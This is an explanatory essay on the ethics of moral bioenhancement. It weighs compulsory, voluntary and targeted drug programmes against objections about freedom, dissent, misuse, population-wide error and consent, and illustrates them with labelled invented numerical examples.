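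Torres concludes that moral bioenhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable. An invented example shows how voluntary use could be worse than both. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 dangerous people are callous and the other 100 are zealots who believe they would be saving the world. The drug halves the danger from each callous person but triples the danger from each zealot. Half of the zealots volunteer for the drug because they care about morality, compared with a tenth of the callous.

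| Policy | Yearly risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the drug | 63% |
| Volunteers take the drug | 65% |
| Everyone takes the drug | 53% |

In this example, offering the drug to volunteers is worse than banning it, and compulsion is better than both. But if 200 of the 1,000 were zealots, compulsion would not change the risk, and if more than 200 were, it would increase the risk. Nobody knows how many of the people who might cause a catastrophe are callous and how many are sincere, though Fiske and Rai's work on morally motivated violence is a reason to expect that many are sincere. Without knowing the proportions, a government could not be confident that compulsion would make anyone safer.

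### Who would design and approve the programme

If people are morally inadequate, then morally inadequate people would be running any compulsory programme. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge this as the "bootstrapping" problem. Andersson argues that it creates a dilemma. If officials write the rules before anyone is enhanced, their moral faults will affect the rules. If people are enhanced first, nobody trustworthy will have supervised the process. And if officials are already good enough to run the programme well, Andersson doubts that anyone needs it.

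The philosopher Owen Schaefer replied beneath the post that people can be fallible without being bad. Most of their moral decisions may be sound, but an occasional failure can be catastrophic. They can use their usually reliable judgement to guard against such failures, as they already do when they make laws. Schaefer also noted that the dilemma would count equally against moral education, since parents and teachers have faults too. Andersson accepted the comparison but thought that a biomedical programme would be riskier, partly because a student who dislikes a lecture can stop listening.

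Schaefer's reply works well for faults that people recognize in themselves. A man who knows he has a violent temper may vote for a drug that would calm him, just as the selfish herdsmen would vote for a fine that protected their pasture. The reply works less well when people do not regard their weak motives as a fault. Persson and Savulescu fear that voters will not make sacrifices for poor foreigners and future generations, but these same voters would have to approve a drug that made them want to. If a majority were willing to approve it for that reason, they could probably pass the carbon tax without the drug.

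A secret programme would not need the voters' approval, but it would depend entirely on the few people who ran it. No parliament, court or newspaper could correct their mistakes. Crutchfield suggests that the administrators could take the enhancement too, which might strengthen their moral motivation to keep the secret. But it might equally strengthen their motivation to reveal it, since many people with a keen sense of justice would object to secretly drugging the public.

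Officials could abuse such a programme even if the drug did nothing. Robert Sparrow warns in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (2014) that a bogus science of enhancement could help authoritarians rule unjustly or give some people more political power than others for no good reason. For example, a government could announce that its ministers had taken the drug and its opponents had not, and use this to justify ignoring an election.

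## What the policy would cost, and whether the best outcome is enough

A utilitarian would count the drug's side effects in S, the harm that the policy itself causes, along with the damage done if a government used a bogus drug to stay in power. Critics of moral bioenhancement think S should also include less tangible losses. People might no longer be free to do wrong, and a society might lose the dissenters who notice its moral mistakes.

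### The freedom to do wrong

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) starts from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks the freedom to fall is essential, because goodness has to be a choice and "there is no virtue in doing what you must." He does not object to moral improvement itself. He recommends upbringing and education, and he prefers laws that give people reasons not to do wrong over measures that make wrongdoing impossible.

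Savulescu and Persson responded with a thought experiment called the God Machine. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes it as an imaginary computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can alter them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft. The machine is not a moral enhancement, because it doesn't strengthen anyone's motives, and Persson and Savulescu don't expect anyone to build it soon, if ever. They use it to ask how valuable it is to be able to do terrible things.

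Persson and Savulescu accept that interfering with freedom is bad in itself, but think that murder, torture and rape are much worse for the victims. Harris compares living under the machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu compare it to living under laws, although they admit that the machine is more restrictive, because people can break a law. Harris also objects that people could no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from cheating on their taxes, and that whatever someone might learn from torturing a child is not worth the child's suffering.

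Suppose the machine would prevent 1,000 murders a year in a country of 50 million people, and each victim would otherwise have lived for another 40 years. Each year, it would save 40,000 years of life, or about seven hours for each inhabitant. A utilitarian who values freedom only for its effects would approve of the machine if people lost less well-being, on average, from living under it for a year than they get from seven hours of life. Most people never come close to killing anyone, so they would lose very little unless they hated the thought of a computer reading their minds.

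Someone who values freedom for its own sake would add a further loss for every inhabitant, even if nobody felt any worse. She is not strictly a utilitarian, but she can still weigh the losses against the gains. If she thinks the ability to commit murder is worth more to each person than seven hours of life a year, she should reject the machine. However, murder victims also lose their freedom, so she has to count 40,000 years of lost freedom in the machine's favor.

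Pugh (2017) argues in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that Harris still has to explain why the freedom to fall should outweigh the value of people behaving well. Forsberg and Douglas describe one answer from the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, who considers the ability to choose between good and evil the "essence of being human" and far more valuable than good behaviour. His view would settle the matter for anyone who shares it, but the victims' families might not share it.

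The two sides also disagree about whether people lose any freedom if they never try to do what the machine forbids. Persson and Savulescu argue that a man who wants to stay in a room stays there freely, even if someone has locked the door without his knowledge. Harris replies that if officials secretly cancelled your passport, you would lose something even if you never tried to travel. Similarly, some seriously ill people keep a lethal dose of painkillers in case they need it. If someone replaced the painkillers with sugar pills, these people would lose an important freedom, even if they never tried to use the dose.

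In *Better Living Through Chemistry* (2013), Sparrow makes a related political objection, using the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. A utilitarian would count the chance of the master turning cruel, and any fear this caused. Sparrow thinks people under the God Machine would lose their freedom even if it only ever prevented serious crimes.

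These objections are much weaker against a drug like the one in the earlier example. People who took it did a fifth less preventable harm, so they were clearly still free to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu also argue that women are generally more sympathetic than men but no less free. But a drug strong enough to make would-be mass murderers harmless would be much more like the God Machine, and only a very strong drug would do much to prevent a catastrophe that one person could cause.

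### Dissent and moral mistakes

The freedom to do wrong also protects people who are only thought to be doing wrong. Victorian Britain treated sex between men as a grave crime. If the Victorians had built a God Machine, they might have set it to stop men from even considering such sex, and the people with the most reason to challenge the law would never have known they had a reason to challenge it.

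Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, bases a general argument on this kind of danger. He calls an enhancement "direct" if it aims to bring people's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the enhancer thinks is right, and the enhancer can be wrong. Following John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, Schaefer argues that societies discover their moral errors because some people disagree with the majority. Widespread direct enhancement would reduce disagreement, just as government censorship would. If the programme were mistaken, it would leave fewer critics to point out its faults than most bad policies do.

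Suppose a drug makes people follow their society's moral views more faithfully, and this does 5 units of good a year. One of those views is mistaken and does 10 units of harm a year. Dissenters would have overturned it after 20 years, but the drug delays this until year 60. The drug does 300 units of good over the 60 years, but the extra 40 years of error do 400 units of harm. The drug would have been worthwhile if the mistaken view had done less than 7.5 units of harm a year. Nobody could make this calculation in advance, because a society does not know which of its moral views are mistaken.

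Enhancers could try to avoid the problem by choosing uncontroversial targets. The philosopher David DeGrazia suggests targeting traits that any reasonable moral view would condemn, such as sadism and prejudice against outsiders. Schaefer objects that agreement disappears when people work out the details. Nearly everyone favours justice, but anyone designing a programme to strengthen it would have to decide what justice is and how much it matters compared with kindness. His objection is convincing for altruism and justice, but much less so for sadism, because hardly anyone thinks people should be more sadistic.

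Advocates can also say that a morally stagnant society is better than no society. Schaefer answers with Mill's example of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, a wise man who persecuted Christians because he thought society would fall apart without religious unity. The example is a good reason to distrust rulers who claim that an emergency justifies suppressing dissent. But it doesn't show that every emergency is imaginary, and human extinction would end moral progress too.

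Persson and Savulescu could also point out that they want to strengthen each person's drive to do what that person thinks is right, which would make dissenters more determined as well. That is a fair reply if the drug does only this, but the majority would also become more determined and might be less willing to tolerate dissenters. Shook (2018), in *Is Moral Enhancement a Right, or a Threat to Rights?*, warns against intensifying "moral righteousness", which makes people impose conformity on others. A self-righteous majority could override other people's rights and delay social progress.

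Schaefer would rather improve how people reach their moral views than decide what those views should be. People could become better at spotting contradictions, understanding moral concepts and resisting biases, such as favouring evidence that confirms what they already believe. In *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer and Savulescu (2016) recommend making people such as judges, jurors and government officials more reliable in this way. Savulescu's co-authorship suggests that this approach is compatible with moral bioenhancement.

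Schaefer also wants to reduce weakness of will, so that people act on their conclusions more often. But their conclusions may be wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, but can't bring himself to do it. With a stronger will, he would have betrayed his friend. Schaefer thinks such cases are unusual, because people usually take more into account when they deliberate than when they give in to an impulse. But if Fiske and Rai are right that most violence is morally motivated, many men may think someone deserves a beating and hold back only because they can't bring themselves to do it.

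Schaefer's proposal may be a better argument for schools than for drugs. In his doctoral thesis, *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*, Schaefer (2014) concludes that ordinary, non-moral education is one of the best moral enhancers we have. If he is right, protecting dissent is a reason to prefer education, a traditional means, to moral bioenhancement.

### Misuse

Sparrow argues that governments are much more likely to misuse a technology for shaping people's motives than to use it well. A drug that could reliably change motives would be useful for many purposes, and he expects that it would be easier to make people docile than to make them act for the right reasons. He concludes that moral enhancement would be too dangerous in a country without strong democratic institutions and citizens who could resist a demagogue. He suspects that a country with those advantages could solve its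 problems without it.

The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. Many democracies regulate psychiatric drugs reasonably well and do not use them to sedate political opponents, but they still give less foreign aid than the United Nations target. Institutions that prevent the abuse of a drug can still fail to overcome voters' indifference to strangers.

Forsberg and Douglas also describe two replies to Sparrow's objection about power. John Danaher points out that genes, families and schools already influence how people behave, and asks why biomedical enhancement should be a special threat to freedom. Huang argues that Sparrow's objection would rule out many accepted forms of moral education. Sparrow had tried to distinguish moral education from biomedical enhancement by saying that a teacher must be able to justify what she teaches, and that her pupil may answer back and even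 change the teacher's mind. Taking a pill involves no such exchange, which is a real difference for a teenager in a classroom but a smaller one for a toddler whose parents are teaching him not to bite.

Persson and Savulescu accept that officials could administer moral bioenhancement badly. To guard against this, they imagine an elected assembly that reviews which acts the God Machine prevents. Some acts, such as killing innocent people without their consent, would be on a permanent list of forbidden acts, and others on a permanent list of allowed ones. If the members tried to change either list, the machine would alter their decision. This could stop a future dictator from legalizing murder, but it would also make any mistake in the lists impossible to correct.

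Even a fairly small risk of misuse could outweigh the benefits. The drug in the earlier example had a net benefit of 10 units. If a government that misused it would cause a net loss of 60, the drug would be worse than doing nothing if the chance of misuse were above one in seven. Street lighting carries less of this risk because a government would find it much harder to use lighting to oppress people.

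The risk also weakens the case for research, because other governments can read the results. In the earlier example, testing the drug first was 9.5 units better than going straight to street lighting. If publishing the trial would cause 10 units of expected harm by helping a dictator abroad, the government should skip the trial and install the lights.

### Mistakes in a whole population

Giving a drug to a million people multiplies its benefits as well as its harms. A universal programme is especially risky because everyone may go wrong in the same way at the same time. Suppose a court's three judges decide by majority, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging a case. If their mistakes are independent, the court gets only 2.8% of cases wrong, because two sound judges can outvote a mistaken one. If a drug gives all three the same bias, so that they misjudge the same cases, the court gets 10%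 wrong.

Jona Specker begins a doctoral thesis on moral enhancement with a 1965 story by Stanisław Lem, in which two well-meaning characters try to improve society with a drug that makes people share one another's feelings. Soon people in the city are slapping and kicking each other. If just one person had taken the drug, calmer neighbours could have looked after him.

Problems are also harder to discover when everyone has taken a drug, because nobody is left to compare them with and the drug may have changed the feelings they would use to judge the results. The devoted mother in the earlier example did more harm after the drug doubled her love for her son, but she probably wouldn't conclude that she loved him too much.

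Douglas notes that psychiatrists often use drugs with imprecise effects and manage the risk by monitoring patients closely. This works because the psychiatrist has not taken the drug and can usually stop the treatment. The table uses the earlier drug, which is equally likely to have a net benefit of 40 units or a net loss of 20, to show how much being able to stop is worth. It gives totals over ten years, assuming that those figures are yearly and that the government can find out after the first year whether the drug works.

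| Policy | If the drug works | If it doesn't | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that nobody can reverse | 400 | −200 | 100 |
| Street lighting | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Drug, stopped after a year if it fails | 400 | −20 | 190 |
| Drug, replaced by lighting after a year if it fails | 400 | 133 | 266.5 |

Street lighting is better than the irreversible drug but worse than an otherwise identical drug that people can stop taking. Being able to stop is worth 90 units, and being able to switch to lighting adds another 76.5.

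The effects of tablets are usually easier to reverse than genetic changes or changes made in childhood that become part of someone's personality. If moral bioenhancement works best on children, as Persson and Savulescu expect, the most effective programme might also be the hardest to undo. People can stop taking tablets, as most of the men in the sertraline trial did, which means losing any benefit but also protects them if the drug turns out to be harmful.

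A government could also leave some people untreated so that researchers could compare them with everyone else. If it left out a tenth of the recipients in the original example, and costs and side effects fell in proportion, it would give up only 1 of the 10 units of net benefit. That would be a small loss to accept for protection against a mistake that nobody could otherwise detect.

### Are some means wrong whatever they achieve?

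If moral bioenhancement still produced a better outcome than every alternative after all these costs were counted, a utilitarian would say that the government was required to introduce it. Many other people think there are limits on what anyone may do to produce a good outcome, but they disagree about what those limits are.

The best outcome may not be enough if it also matters how people improve. A man might stop shouting at his children after months of reflection, or after taking a tablet. Harris has suggested that direct methods like the tablet produce only superficial improvement. In *Enhancing moral conformity and enhancing moral worth* (2014), Douglas asks whether moral worth could justify this concern. Moral conformity means doing what one has moral reason to do, while moral worth is roughly the credit a person deserves for doing it. Douglas examines and rejects three arguments, all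 inspired by Kant, that direct methods would contribute less to moral worth than methods like reflection, even if they increased conformity just as much.

A drug might even help someone act on principle. *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement* points out that reducing aggression could be useful even to someone who thinks morality depends on reason. If the tablet calms the father enough for him to see that he is frightening his children, he may then stop because he knows he should.

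Even if taking the tablet made his improvement less admirable, that would be a poor reason to forbid it. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* suggests that nobody should die or suffer mistreatment while a woman called Alison improves herself through effort. Critics need a stronger objection than that the person deserves less credit if they want to rule out an effective method completely.

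Consent is one reason the best outcome may not be enough. Suppose a violent man refuses an injection that would prevent him from assaulting two people. A utilitarian would compare the harm of forcing it on him with the harm of the assaults. Someone who believes that nobody may alter another adult's mind without permission would refuse to inject him, even though two people would get hurt. Schaefer gives a related reason, arguing that direct enhancement replaces a person's will with the enhancer's. We would blame Alex if she punched Ben because she disliked him, but not if Carlos had used a mind-control device to make her do it.

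Persson and Savulescu reply that a right to autonomy does not include a right to commit atrocities. That is true, but people can object to a method without claiming a right to do what it prevents. People have no right to keep stolen goods, but they can object to the police searching every house on their street each night.

Limits of this kind need not be absolute. Just as Ross would break a promise for a large enough benefit, someone with a similar view about consent might allow doctors to force a drug on a man about to release an engineered plague, but not on a burglar. She would also want good evidence that the drug would work, because even an enormous danger doesn't justify forcing a drug on someone if it won't prevent the harm.

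### Voluntary, targeted and universal programmes

These disagreements matter least when adults choose a drug for themselves. Sparrow accepts that this may be compatible with their autonomy, and Schaefer does not object to individuals enhancing themselves. Someone who makes consent a strict limit would let people take or refuse the drug. A utilitarian would say that a person ought to take it if that would produce the best outcome. Schaefer's argument about dissent would still apply if subsidies or advertising persuaded most of the population to take the same drug.

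A programme aimed at repeat violent offenders would appeal to a utilitarian because it could prevent a good deal of harm by treating few people, and everyone else could still dissent and notice if something went wrong. Courts in some countries already use drugs in a similar way. Douglas (2015), in *The Morality of Moral Neuroenhancement*, mentions testosterone-lowering medication used to prevent sexual reoffending.

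If consent is a strict requirement, such a programme is permissible only if the offenders agree to it. Forsberg and Douglas ask whether a prisoner can validly consent when the alternative is to stay in prison. One could argue that the offer does not wrong him as long as his original sentence was fair, since he can refuse and serve the rest of his sentence. But if judges lengthened sentences to make the offer more tempting, they would be using prison to force offenders to accept.

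Governments already imprison people without their consent, so anyone who accepts prison but rejects compulsory medication has to explain the difference. Ten years in prison may harm someone more than taking a daily tablet would. One answer is that prison restricts where people can go but leaves them free to think what they like, although a long sentence can change someone's character too.

A compulsory programme for everyone would be the hardest to justify on any of these views. Utilitarianism could still require it if it prevented enough harm, but the programme would carry the greatest risks of suppressing dissent and repeating the same error in millions of people. Someone who values freedom for its own sake would also count the freedom lost by the many people who would never have seriously hurt anyone. If consent is an absolute limit, the programme would be wrong even if it saved more lives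 than any other policy. Someone who allows exceptions to that limit might accept the programme as the only way to prevent human extinction, but would first want to know why the government could not guard the laboratories instead.
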